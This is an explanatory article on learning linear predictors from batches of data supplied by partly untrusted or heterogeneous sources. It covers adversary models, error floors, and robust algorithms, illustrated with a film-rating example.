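# Learning linear predictors from untrusted or mixed-source batches

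## What is the batch model, and what can go wrong in it?

Linear regression is the standard method for predicting a number from a list of features. Each feature gets a weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum. In the batch model, the training data come from many sources, such as users, devices or paid annotators, and each source supplies a small group of samples called a batch. Some sources follow the relationship we want to learn. Others may be faulty, malicious, or honest but following a different relationship, and nobody knows in advance which are which. Researchers study how accurately one can still find the weights, and how much data and computing time that takes.

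Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced the model for a simpler task, estimating how often each item in a finite set occurs. Their motivating example was phone autocorrect. Millions of people send text messages, but no single person types enough to reveal which word usually follows another, and a few accounts may belong to people trying to sabotage the system. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, extended the theory to continuous distributions and to classification. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, extended it to linear regression in the hard case where most sources are bad.

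### The model and a running example

There are m sources, and each supplies n samples. (If some supply more, one keeps the first n.) A sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers, the features, and y is the label. A batch is good if its n samples are independent draws from one common distribution in which

y = w*·x + noise.

Here w* is the unknown regression vector, w*·x is the weighted sum of the features, and the noise has mean zero and variance at most σ². A fraction α of the batches are good, and the remaining fraction β = 1 − α may contain anything. The learner knows which samples arrived together but not which batches are good. It must return a vector close to w* in Euclidean distance.

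*Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) and *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) both use recommendation as motivation, so film ratings make a convenient example. Suppose a service describes every film by d = 100 features (genre, length, decade and so on), and m = 10,000 users have each rated n = 4 films. The label is the rating in stars minus the overall average, and the noise has a standard deviation of one star. One user's ratings give four equations in 100 unknowns, so a 96-dimensional family of weight vectors fits them perfectly, and we can learn very little about w* from that user alone. Batches this small are realistic. Jain and colleagues cite findings that an overwhelming number of users rate only a few items, while rare users rate hundreds.

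### Least squares and one bad sample

The natural approach is to pool all 40,000 ratings and apply least squares, which picks the w that minimises the sum of (y − w·x)² over all samples. This works very well with honest data. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the typical error is about σ√(d/N) for N samples, which here is √(100/40,000) = 0.05.

A single bad sample can ruin a least-squares fit. Suppose there is one feature, the true weight is 2, and the three samples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have no noise. The least-squares weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 28/14 = 2. If an adversary adds a fourth sample with x = 1 and a label y of their choosing, the weight becomes (28 + y)/15. A label of −28 makes it 0, a label of −1,528 makes it −100, and a label of 15t − 28 makes it any target t. With more honest data, the adversary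 needs a more extreme label, but one bad sample is still enough.

Capping the labels does not solve the problem, because an extreme input can also distort the fit. A sample with the ordinary label 2 but x = 1,000 pulls the weight down to 2,028/1,000,014, or about 0.002. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that even a small fraction of outliers, in the labels or in the inputs, can bias least squares arbitrarily. This happens because one sample contributes (w·x − y)x to the gradient of the squared loss, and that product has no upper limit.

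A careful adversary can evade a filter that deletes extreme values by keeping every rating within the normal range. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 users are fakes who rate films as ordinary users do, but add two stars to anything animated. Pooled least squares then overstates the weight on animation by about 0.2 stars, a tenth of what the fakes add. That is four times the sampling error, and it stays at 0.2 with a million users if a tenth of them are fakes. The fakes can't be identified from any single rating. Some error of this kind is unavoidable however much data there is, but because the data come in batches, the unavoidable error is smaller than the error from pooling.

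### Three situations

What the learner can achieve depends on how many sources are bad and on what "bad" means. When only a minority are corrupted, α is above one half and the learner can return a single answer. Theorems for this case often need β to be well below one half. Qiao and Valiant proved theirs for β under 1/900, and Jain and Orlitsky proved theirs for β up to 0.4.

When most batches are corrupted, α is below one half. The learner then cannot reliably give a single correct answer, because the adversary can invent a population of users who share a different set of weights. Instead, the learner returns a short list of candidates.

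There may also be no adversary. Some users love horror and others hate it, so the honest users fall into k subgroups, each with its own regression vector. If half of them add a star for horror and half subtract one, least squares on the pooled data gives horror a weight near zero, which is wrong for every user. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, studied this case with the sources as "tasks", each with a few labelled examples. Formally, this is a case of corruption if one subgroup is treated as good and all other users as bad. Das and colleagues point out that a method for corrupted data therefore recovers every subgroup if α is set to the smallest subgroup's share. Once a list of vectors exists, a few held-out ratings from a user are enough to pick the vector that fits that user best. Honest subgroups are still easier to handle than an adversary,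 because their users aren't trying to imitate one another.

All of these situations occur in the training of AI systems. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model while keeping their raw data local. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, model this as a set of workers with local datasets, an unknown subset of whom are malicious. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, give each client its own linear final layer on top of a shared representation, because when honest clients differ, a single set of parameters leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Human feedback for language models has the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and Xu, Wei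 and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, start from the problem that each user provides few labels. A bad majority is a real worry here, since the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) can learn the opposite of the intended goal if systematically opposed annotators outnumber the others. Crowd workers who secretly use a language model to answer for them are a newer source of unreliable batches, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that countermeasures such as disabling copy-paste can reduce the practice but not end it. Preference labels are usually comparisons rather than numbers, so linear regression is a simplified model of them.

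### Who picks the bad batches

"A tenth of the batches are bad" can mean several things. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) defines two adversaries, both of whom see all the data and know the learning algorithm. A fixed-set adversary, such as hackers who control 1,000 particular accounts, can rewrite only the batches from certain sources, chosen before the data exist. A flexible-set adversary reads all 10,000 batches first and then chooses which 1,000 to rewrite.

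The flexible-set adversary is strictly stronger because it can remove good data selectively. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of half a star when averaged over a user's four ratings. If the adversary removes the 1,000 users with the highest average noise, the mean noise of the remaining 9,000 falls by about 0.1 stars, even though all 9,000 are genuine. With a fixed-set adversary, the untouched batches remain a fair sample. Konstantinov and colleagues use the same learner against both, but their error bound is looser for the flexible-set adversary because it has to hold for every possible set of surviving sources at once.

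Das and colleagues let the bad batches depend on the good ones but keep the good ones as independent draws, so theirs is a fixed-set adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a milder definition, in which each batch is good with probability α and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution. The number of bad batches is then random (with β = 0.1 and 10,000 users, typically between 940 and 1,060). More importantly, the bad batches cannot depend on the contents of the good ones.

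If two adversaries differ only in whether they see the data before acting, the difference matters less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for any type of corruption, an adversary who sees the data first is no stronger than one who must commit in advance, provided that the learner collects polynomially more data and runs its algorithm on a random subsample. A data point in their theorem can be a whole batch, so a guarantee for randomly bad batches then extends to a fixed-set adversary. However, the equivalence is mostly one of principle, because the sample grows to at least the fourth power of its original size, which would turn 10,000 batches into at least 10¹⁶.

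*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares corruption of a random subset of examples with corruption of a subset the adversary picks, which lets it choose which good data disappear. The paper covers yes-or-no functions and single examples rather than batches. The two kinds of corruption are essentially equivalent if an efficient algorithm has to succeed for every input distribution. For one fixed input distribution, the tolerable corruption rates can differ by any factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Regression theorems fall somewhere between these settings because they restrict the inputs without fixing their distribution. It therefore seems safest not to assume that a guarantee against a fixed-set adversary also holds against a flexible-set adversary.

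### Why the interesting batches are small

If n = 1, every rating comes from a different user, so the grouping into batches gives no information. The problem is then ordinary regression with a fraction β of corrupt samples.

At the other extreme, n is well above d. A user's 1,000 ratings are enough to estimate the 100 weights to within about √(100/1,000), or 0.3, without data from other users. The learner then only has to find a good user, and ten users picked at random include at least one with probability 97 per cent even when α = 0.3. Kong and colleagues describe the same contrast for honest subgroups. When each source has on the order of d samples, about k log k sources are enough to learn all k vectors, but with one sample per source the methods they surveyed needed exponentially many sources.

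Diakonikolas and colleagues regard batch sizes n above 1 but far below d as the most meaningful, since a real source rarely supplies enough data to learn a predictor from that source alone. A batch of four ratings cannot determine 100 weights, but it can be used to check proposed weights by computing their errors on the four films and looking at the direction of those errors. Averaging over four ratings halves the standard deviation of the noise in that check, and a fake user's whole batch has to pass it.

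### What the theorems assume about good data

Bad batches may contain anything, so the assumptions apply only to the good ones. Das and colleagues give a typical list, and Jain and colleagues use nearly the same one.

The inputs must have a bounded condition number, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest values that the average of (x·u)² takes as u ranges over all directions of length one. This means films must vary appreciably in every combination of features. If "superhero film" and "based on a comic" almost always occur together, it is hard to tell from ratings how much each feature contributes. Two features of equal variance with a correlation of 0.98 give a condition number of 99.

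The inputs must also be hypercontractive, which means that fourth moments are under the control of second moments. For some constant C and every direction u,

E[(x·u)⁴] ≤ C · (E[(x·u)²])².

A Gaussian satisfies this with C = 3. A feature that equals 1 for one film in a thousand and 0 otherwise needs C = 1,000. Such rare, large values are a problem because an honest user who rates that film looks much like an outlier, and a method that removes outliers may remove that user too. The condition still permits fairly heavy tails, so it is considerably more general than the Gaussian assumption in many earlier papers on mixed regression.

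Finally, the noise must be independent of the input, with mean zero and variance at most σ². Real ratings violate this a little. Viewers may disagree more about horror than about documentaries, and a film with a predicted score of 4.9 out of 5 can't be rated much higher than predicted. Das and colleagues also make the technical assumption that the length of x is at most of order √d.

A less obvious assumption is that all good users draw their films from the same distribution. Jain and colleagues relax it by letting each subgroup have its own input distribution and allowing batches within a subgroup to differ slightly. For the original task of estimating frequencies, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* that such variation increases the error by at most a constant times ω if every honest person's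 distribution lies within total variation distance ω of the target.

### Notation in the literature

The same letters mean different things in different papers, and β varies the most. Jain and Orlitsky use it for the corrupt fraction, Diakonikolas and colleagues for the regression vector, Das and colleagues for weights on batches, and Kamath and colleagues for the probability of failure.

| Work | Batches | Samples per batch | Good fraction | Bad fraction | Target |
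|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols used here | m | n | α | β = 1 − α | w* |
| Qiao and Valiant | m | k | 1 − ε | ε | distribution p |
| Jain and Orlitsky | m | n | 1 − β | β | distribution p |
| Kong and colleagues | n | tᵢ | pⱼ for subgroup j | none | w₁, …, w_k |
| Konstantinov and colleagues | N | m | 1 − α | α | best hypothesis |
| Das and colleagues | m | n | α | 1 − α | w* |
| Jain and colleagues | \|B_s\| small, \|B_m\| medium | at least 2; at least n_m | α_s, α_m | no symbol | wᵢ |
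| Diakonikolas and colleagues | m | n | α | 1 − α | β* |
| Kamath and colleagues | n | m | 1 − η | η | distribution μ |

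## How much error can a corrupted minority force, however much data there is?

Every proof that some error is unavoidable, even with unlimited data and computing time, takes two different possible truths and shows that an adversary can make the data look the same under both. The learner then gives the same answer in either case, which must be wrong in at least one.

### Single samples

Jain and Orlitsky give an example in which a million people each answer one yes-or-no question, and a tenth of them are corrupt. Suppose every honest person answers yes and every corrupt person answers no. The data would be 90 per cent yes, but they would also be 90 per cent yes if a tenth of the honest people answered no and the corrupt people did so at the same rate. The honest share of yes answers could therefore be 100 or 90 per cent, and the safest estimate is 95, which is off by five points either way.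 In general, a corrupt fraction β forces an error of β/2, and adding more people does not reduce it.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the classical limit for classification. The learner wants a rule that gives every item one of two labels, and the error is the probability of mislabelling a fresh item. Each training example is corrupt with probability β. In simplified form, their argument uses one item, of probability q, that two candidate rules label differently. Honest examples of this item make up (1 − β)q of the data. The adversary spends the whole share β on the same item with the opposite label. If (1 − β)q = β, both labels are equally common whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess costs

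q = β/(1 − β).

For β = 0.1, the worst-case error is 11.1 per cent. Using a coin toss to predict on the item halves this error. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) gives the matching limit on the corruption rate. For a target error of 10 per cent, the rate must stay below 16.7 per cent with coin tosses and 9.1 per cent without them.

An adversary who also chooses which examples to corrupt can do more damage. Suppose the disputed item has probability 2β. The adversary flips the label on half of the item's appearances, which corrupts a fraction β of all examples, the most it is allowed, and the labels again split evenly. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* that no algorithm that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 2β, or 20 per cent in this example. The limit is higher because this adversary, like a flexible-set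 one, destroys honest evidence as well as adding false evidence.

Random mistakes do not create such a floor. If every label flips at random with probability 0.1, nine tenths of the labels on any item are correct, so with enough data the majority label is the right one. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random flips at any rate clearly below one half.

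The lower bounds on error under malicious noise are close to the best possible. Kearns and Li showed that a rule which nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample has an error of at most about 4β. The lowest error that can be guaranteed from single samples is therefore of order β, though finding such a rule may take a very long time.

### The same argument for whole batches

When data come in batches, a corrupt source has to supply a whole batch that could have come from an honest one. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of a batch of n samples under two candidate truths. The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. On a plot of both probability curves, δ is the area between them where P₂ is higher, which equals the area where P₁ is higher.

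The adversary wants the data to follow one common curve under both truths, and a suitable choice is the upper outline of the two curves, scaled by 1 − β. If P₁ is the truth, honest batches already supply (1 − β)P₁. The adversary must add the part where P₂ is higher, which has total mass (1 − β)δ. If P₂ is the truth, the adversary adds the part where P₁ is higher, which has the same mass. The corrupt batches have mass β, so the attack works whenever (1 − β)δ ≤ β, that is, whenever

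δ ≤ β/(1 − β).

For β = 0.1, two possible true models cannot be told apart if their batch distributions are within 1/9 of each other in total variation distance. Any corrupt batches not needed to hide the difference can contain the same data in both cases.

This attack does not require the adversary to see any data, because the corrupt batches are independent draws from a distribution fixed in advance. The resulting floor therefore applies to every adversary in the previous section, including the mildest one. (The number of corrupt batches is random in this version, but with many batches an adversary can stay within a strict limit by corrupting at a rate slightly below β.)

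### The floor for linear regression

Consider a single feature, with x = 1 for animated films and x = −1 for all others. Ratings follow y = wx + noise, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For each user, take the average of x·y over the n ratings. This average is Gaussian with mean w and standard deviation σ/√n, and it contains everything the batch reveals about w. If two candidate weights differ by Δ, the distance between their batch distributions is

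δ = 2Φ(√n·Δ/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Setting δ = 1/9 gives √n·Δ/(2σ) = 0.14. The two weights can thus be 0.28σ/√n apart without the learner being able to tell which is right. The safest answer is the midpoint, which is off by 0.14σ/√n. For small β, the general formula is about 1.25·σβ/((1 − β)√n), so the floor is of order σβ/√n.

With β = 0.1 and σ equal to one star, the unavoidable error is 0.14 stars for n = 1, 0.014 stars for n = 100 and 0.0014 stars for n = 10,000. In the running example, where each user rates four films, it is 0.07 stars.

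When each user in this attack gives four ratings, the candidate weights are 0 and 0.14, and an honest user's average varies around the true weight with a standard deviation of half a star. If the true weight is 0, the fake users choose averages that are typically about 0.6 stars above the midpoint of 0.07. Many honest users have averages that high, so no filter can identify individual fakes. The full set of averages is also symmetric around 0.07, exactly as it would be if the true weight were 0.14 and the fakes chose averages below the midpoint.

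The constant depends somewhat on the inputs. If x is Gaussian with unit variance, the floor for n = 1 rises from 0.14 to 0.18 stars, and the difference fades as n grows. Adding features does not raise the floor, because two candidate vectors need to differ in only one direction. However, the floor is higher in directions where the inputs hardly vary. If the inputs are Gaussian and x·u has variance λ along a direction u, the floor in that direction is larger by a factor of 1/√λ. For two unit-variance features with a correlation of 0.98, like "superhero film" and "based on a comic" in the earlier example, the variance along their difference is 0.02, so the learner's error there can be seven times as large. This is one reason the theorems assume a bounded condition number.

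Gaussian noise is one of the cases those theorems cover, so the floor applies to them too.

### Sampling error and the number of batches

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a bound that includes the ordinary sampling error. In their setting, m machines each hold n samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian, each machine is corrupt with probability β, and the task is to estimate the mean. With σ treated as a constant, they showed that any algorithm has a constant probability of an error of order at least

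β/√n + √(d/(mn)).

The proof gives a geometric reason for the √n. A batch of n samples forms a single vector with dn entries, whose mean is the original mean repeated n times. If two candidate means are a distance Δ apart, the means of the corresponding batch vectors are √n·Δ apart, so the adversary has to choose candidates that are √n times closer together to stay hidden. The second term is the usual error from mn honest samples.

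In the running example (β = 0.1, n = 4, d = 100 and m = 10,000), both terms equal 0.05, ignoring constants. With a million users, the sampling term falls to 0.005, but the corruption term stays at 0.05. The terms are equal when m = d/β², whatever the batch size, so recruiting many more sources than that brings little benefit.

It can therefore be better to collect more data from each source than to find more sources. Suppose the service can collect 40,000 ratings in total. With four ratings from each of 10,000 users, the one-feature floor is 0.07 stars. With 40 ratings from each of 1,000 users, the floor drops to 0.022 stars and the sampling term is unchanged. This assumes that a tenth of the users are corrupt in both cases.

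### Frequencies, and honest sources that drift

For the original task of estimating how often each item occurs, Qiao and Valiant proved a similar floor and allowed honest sources to differ slightly. Each good batch may come from its own distribution, as long as this lies within total variation distance η of the target. No algorithm can then guarantee, with probability above one half, an error below

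η + β/(2√(2n)).

The bound holds for β below 1/2 and η below 1/4. (Their paper measures error in a way that doubles these figures, and Jain and Orlitsky restate the result in the form used here.)

The proof needs only two possible items, so a source's batch amounts to n tosses of a coin. Take two coins that land heads with probability (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2. The total variation distance between single tosses is γ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data separate two hypotheses, adds up over independent tosses, and total variation is at most the square root of half that divergence, so the distance for n tosses is at most γ√(2n). If γ = β/√(2n), this distance is at most β, which the adversary can hide. Qiao and Valiant also proved a converse. If two distributions are close enough, the distance between their batches grows at least in proportion to √n, so the adversary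 cannot beat this rate by choosing a different pair.

Drift adds η because every honest batch may lean the same way. Suppose we estimate from the batches that 50 per cent of users type a certain word, and honest users may differ from the target by two percentage points. The target could be 48 or 52 per cent, and no amount of data about these users can determine which. Longer batches do not reduce this part of the error. If β = 0.1 and η = 0.01, drift is the larger term once a batch has 13 samples or more.

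A polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the other term. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives one whose error, when there is no drift, is within a factor of order √(log(1/β)) of the lower bound.

### Why some floors fall as 1/n

Konstantinov and colleagues studied classification from batches and obtained a floor that falls faster with n. It applies to any set of rules that contains two which agree on one item and disagree on another, so almost no useful set of rules escapes it. Even if one rule in the set is perfect, there are data distributions for which a fixed-set adversary forces an error above

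β/(8n)

with probability greater than 1/20, regardless of m.

Their attack relies on a rare item. Suppose users give films a thumbs up or down, all honest users agree about every film, and one obscure film makes up a fraction β/(2n) of viewings. With β = 0.1 and n = 4, that is 1.25 per cent, so about 440 of the 9,000 honest users rate it. The adversary copies those 440 batches into fake accounts and reverses the obscure film's label in the copies. The other 560 fake accounts rate only a common film, correctly. The learner receives 440 batches with a thumbs up for the obscure film and 440 otherwise identical batches with a thumbs down. The data are the same whichever label is honest, so for at least one of the two possible true labels, the learner gets the obscure film wrong at least half the time.

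A wrong guess here gives an error of 1.25 per cent, while the theorem guarantees an error of only 0.3 per cent, and with a small probability. The theorem is weaker because it also covers very small m, where the rare item may by chance appear in more batches than the adversary can copy.

If no rule is perfect, one compares the learner's error with that of the best rule in the set, and the difference is the excess risk. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that it can exceed

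√(d/(1280mn)) + β/(16n)

with probability greater than 1/64. In this formula d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way, and it must be at least 2. The first term is the error that even honest data would leave. The proof finds one bad case for sampling error and another for corruption, and uses whichever is worse, so the sum does not mean that both kinds of damage occur at full strength together. In the running example, with d = 100, the terms are 0.0014 and 0.0016. A million users would cut the sampling term to 0.00014 and leave the other unchanged.

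The rates differ because evidence builds up differently within a batch. In the Gaussian case, every sample gives a little information about the weight. Over n samples, the signal grows in proportion to n and the random variation in proportion to √n, so a batch is √n times as informative as a single sample. The adversary must shrink the difference between the two truths by the same factor. In the rare-item case, a batch reveals the disputed label if it contains the item and otherwise gives no information about it. The chance of containing an item of probability q is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly nq when q is small. To keep this chance near β, the adversary needs an item with a probability of about β/n, which is also the error from mislabelling it. With n = 1, the condition 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ β/(1 − β) gives the limit of Kearns and Li.

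| Samples per batch | Regression weight, in stars | Item frequency, no drift (Qiao and Valiant) | Classification error, perfect rule exists (Konstantinov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.0035 | 0.000125 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.00035 | 0.00000125 |

All the figures are for β = 0.1, and the regression column assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one star.

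The columns measure different things, so the last one does not mean that classification is always easier. With noisy labels, the floor rises from the general bound's β/(16n) to order β/√n. Suppose honest users like a film with probability (1 + γ)/2 or (1 − γ)/2, and the learner must predict a thumbs up or down. Predicting the minority opinion has an excess risk of γ, and by the coin argument, the adversary can hide which opinion is in the majority when γ = β/√(2n). Jain and Orlitsky's upper bound for classification matches the β/√n floor up to a factor of order √(log(1/β)). In regression, by contrast, an error of order σβ/√n in a weight adds only about σ²β²/n to the expected squared prediction error.

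Rare events can also make estimation harder when a single sample can be very large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses an event of probability 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n), again about β/n, in a lower bound for mean estimation. Suppose a variable either is always 0 or equals σ√(n/β) in this event and 0 otherwise. Its variance is at most about σ² in both cases, but the means differ by about σ√(β/n). For β = 0.01 and n = 100, the best guess is off by 0.005σ, about four times the Gaussian floor. This construction does not carry over to regression under the usual assumptions because it would need noise that depends on the input.

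### Why more batches do not help

Even with infinitely many batches, the learner could not tell which of the two truths holds. It would know the exact distribution of the mixture of honest and corrupt batches, but the adversary has made that mixture identical under both. In the rare-item attack, doubling the number of users doubles both the honest batches that contain the item and the fake batches the adversary can use to contradict them.

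This depends on the corrupt fraction staying the same. If there are 1,000 fakes and the service grows from 10,000 users to a million, β falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and every floor proportional to β falls by a factor of 100. Konstantinov and colleagues note that with a fixed number of corrupt sources, β is proportional to 1/m, so β/(8n) shrinks in proportion to 1/(mn), the usual rate for honest data when a perfect rule exists. New users help if they are mostly honest, but not if the attacker can create fake accounts at the same pace.

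More samples per source lower the error floor if the learner keeps track of which samples arrived together. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that merging all the sources first leaves an error of order β, whatever the batch size.

### Why one half is the limit for a single answer

At β = 1/2, the threshold β/(1 − β) equals 1. Total variation distance is never greater than 1, so the adversary can make any two possible honest distributions indistinguishable. If honest users add one star to animated films, the corrupt half can behave exactly like honest users who subtract one, and vice versa, so the data contain the same two groups either way. Longer batches make it easier to sort users into the two groups, but they do not show which group is honest. Qiao and Valiant describe this as a symmetry between the real distribution and the one the adversary chooses.

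The error floor stays low even when β is just below one half. In the one-feature regression problem, it is 0.57σ/√n for β = 0.3, 0.97σ/√n for β = 0.4 and 2.9σ/√n for β = 0.499. With 100 ratings per user, one star of noise and unlimited users, the floor at β = 0.499 is only 0.29 stars. At β = 0.5, the error can't be bounded. Limits such as β < 1/900 in Qiao and Valiant's algorithmic theorem therefore come from the method of proof, and Konstantinov and colleagues' guarantee for classification covers every β below one half.

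When more than half of the batches are corrupted, the alternative to returning a short list is to use information from outside the batches, such as the small amount of data known to be reliable that Qiao and Valiant mention. In the example with animated films, a modest number of ratings from one trusted user would be enough to identify the honest population.

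## How can a predictor be learned when most batches are good?

When most batches are good, an algorithm must use information about which samples share a batch to come near the error floor of order σβ/√n. It can do this by comparing whole batches with one another, deleting batches with unusual contents, or running gradient descent with a robust average of one gradient per batch.

### Comparing whole sources

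Konstantinov and colleagues filter out suspicious sources before any training takes place. Let Rᵢ(h) be the average loss of a predictor h on the batch from source i. The discrepancy between sources i and j is the largest difference that any predictor in the class can produce:

disc(i, j) = max over h of |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|.

If the discrepancy between two batches is small, it makes little difference which one we train on. The algorithm marks a source as trusted if its discrepancy with at least half of the other sources is below a threshold. It then trains on the pooled data from all trusted sources.

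Requiring each source to be close to half of the others works because fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. Any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so including it can do only limited harm. Honest sources pass because they are all close to one another. In the running example, a ring of 1,000 fake users who agree perfectly must still be close to about 4,000 honest users to be trusted.

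In the model with one feature, which is 1 for animated films and −1 for others, suppose each user supplies 100 ratings with one star of noise. Apart from a term for the overall size of the ratings, the discrepancy between two users is proportional to the difference between their averages of x·y. Among 9,000 honest users, these averages range almost 0.4 stars either side of the true weight, so the threshold has to allow differences of about 0.8 stars. Fakes whose average is off by two stars fail the test, while those off by 0.3 stars pass but move the pooled estimate by only 0.03 stars, because they are a tenth of the users. In general, the surviving fakes can be off by roughly the sampling error of one batch, which is of order 1/√n, and they make up at most about a fraction β of the data.

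This gives the rate against a fixed-set adversary. For a fixed class of predictors, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

1/√((1 − β)mn) + β/√n.

The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data alone. With 10,000 users, 100 ratings each and β = 0.1, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.01, while a user who learns alone has an error of order 1/√100 = 0.1. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even if some other participants are malicious. The algorithm does not need to know β, and its error has the usual rate if all the sources are honest.

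Against a flexible-set adversary, the guarantee's second term has β^(1/4)/√n instead of β/√n, which raises it from 0.01 to 0.056. Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof, and a tighter count of the sets of sources that the adversary might leave untouched supports this. There are at most (e/β)^(βm) such sets, and substituting this bound into their general theorem gives a term of order √(β log(e/β)/n), in which β is under a square root instead of a fourth root.

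These rates leave out the number of features, d. For linear classifiers, both terms grow by a factor of about √d, so the damage from corruption is of order β√(d/n). The filter fails completely when batches have far fewer than d samples. Suppose two users each give four thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to films described by 100 features. Linear classifiers can produce every possible labelling of eight points in 100 dimensions, unless the points are in a special position, so one of them gets all of the first user's ratings right and all of the second user's wrong. Every pair of users therefore has the maximum discrepancy of 1, whether or not they are honest. The constants are also large. With 10,000 sources, β = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, one term of the explicit bound falls below 0.1 only when each source has about 2,200 samples.

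Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately leave aside another obstacle, computing time. Finding the linear classifier that maximises the difference between two batches is equivalent to reversing the labels in one batch and minimising the total number of errors, which is computationally hard in many dimensions. (With squared loss and weights of bounded length, the difference is a quadratic function, which computers can maximise quickly.) The method therefore suits a dozen hospitals with thousands of records each much better than 10,000 users with four ratings each.

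### Deleting batches until the frequencies are reliable

Jain and Orlitsky avoid the factor √d by considering one set S of possible samples at a time, such as long animated films with a thumbs up. In good batches, the fraction of samples that belong to S has mean p(S), the true probability of S, and variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/n. The median fraction over all batches is close to p(S) even though some batches are corrupt.

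The algorithm gives each batch a corruption score. The score is zero if the batch's fraction lies within 3√(ln(6e/β)/n) of the median, and otherwise it is the squared distance from the median. If the total score is too high, the algorithm deletes batches one at a time, choosing each at random with probability proportional to its score. Good batches rarely have nonzero scores, so each deleted batch is corrupt with probability at least 0.95. Deletion stops when the total falls below 20βm·ln(6e/β)/n, and the algorithm moves on to the next set.

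Suppose there are 10,000 sources with 10,000 samples each, β = 0.1, and the true probability is 0.5. A batch gets a positive score if its fraction is more than 0.068 from the median, which is over 13 standard deviations for an honest source. If each of the 1,000 fakes overstates the probability by 0.3, the total score starts at about 90. The algorithm deletes fakes until the score falls to about 10, which leaves about 113 of them and reduces the bias in the pooled frequency from 0.03 to 0.004.

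A classifier's error rate is the probability that it accepts an item it should reject plus the probability that it rejects an item it should accept. If the cleaned data give reliable frequencies for both kinds of mistake for every classifier, they also give reliable error rates. Jain and Orlitsky showed that the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the cleaned data then has an excess risk of at most four times the largest error in these frequencies.

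For linear classifiers, the relevant VC dimension is of order d. The theorem then holds for any β up to 0.4 and guarantees an excess risk of order

β√(log(1/β)/n)

once the number of batches is of order d·log(n/β)/β². With d = 100, n = 4 and β = 0.1, that is about 37,000 users before constants. More features mean that we need more users, but they do not increase the final error. This is because the fraction of a batch in one set has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), whatever the number of features. The guarantee still says little about very small batches in practice. For β = 0.1, the zero-score band is wider than 1 unless n is at least 46, so with four ratings per user the algorithm as written would never delete anybody.

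The general method is inefficient because there are too many sets to check. There may be infinitely many linear classifiers, so Jain and Orlitsky replace the class with a finite cover, a collection of sets that approximates every set in the class. For 100 features, β = 0.1 and n = 100, their bound on the size of the cover is more than 10³⁰⁰. The method also has to find the linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is hard with many features even when the data is clean.

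A polynomial-time algorithm exists for a single feature, where a classifier accepts the values in at most a fixed number of intervals. It sorts all the samples, cuts the line into pieces that contain equally many of them, and treats each piece as an item in a discrete distribution. An efficient algorithm for discrete distributions can then find the sets with high corruption scores without trying every set. A linear classifier with one feature is a threshold, so this method covers the case d = 1, but it needs about √n/β times as many batches.

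### Robust gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some weights w and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. For the squared loss, the gradient of one sample is (w·x − y)x, and a batch gradient is the average over the batch's n samples. In a good batch, its expected value is zero at w = w*. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients from all m batches, so a single bad batch can change the result by any amount. Robust versions replace that average with an estimate of the mean that tolerates a fraction β of bad vectors. Averaging n samples makes the standard deviation of a batch gradient √n times smaller than that of a single-sample gradient, so a bad batch can shift the estimate correspondingly less without standing out.

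Yin and colleagues analysed two replacements that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the m batch gradients. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values, and averages the rest. That fraction must be at least β, so the trimmed mean, unlike the median, requires an upper bound on the corruption.

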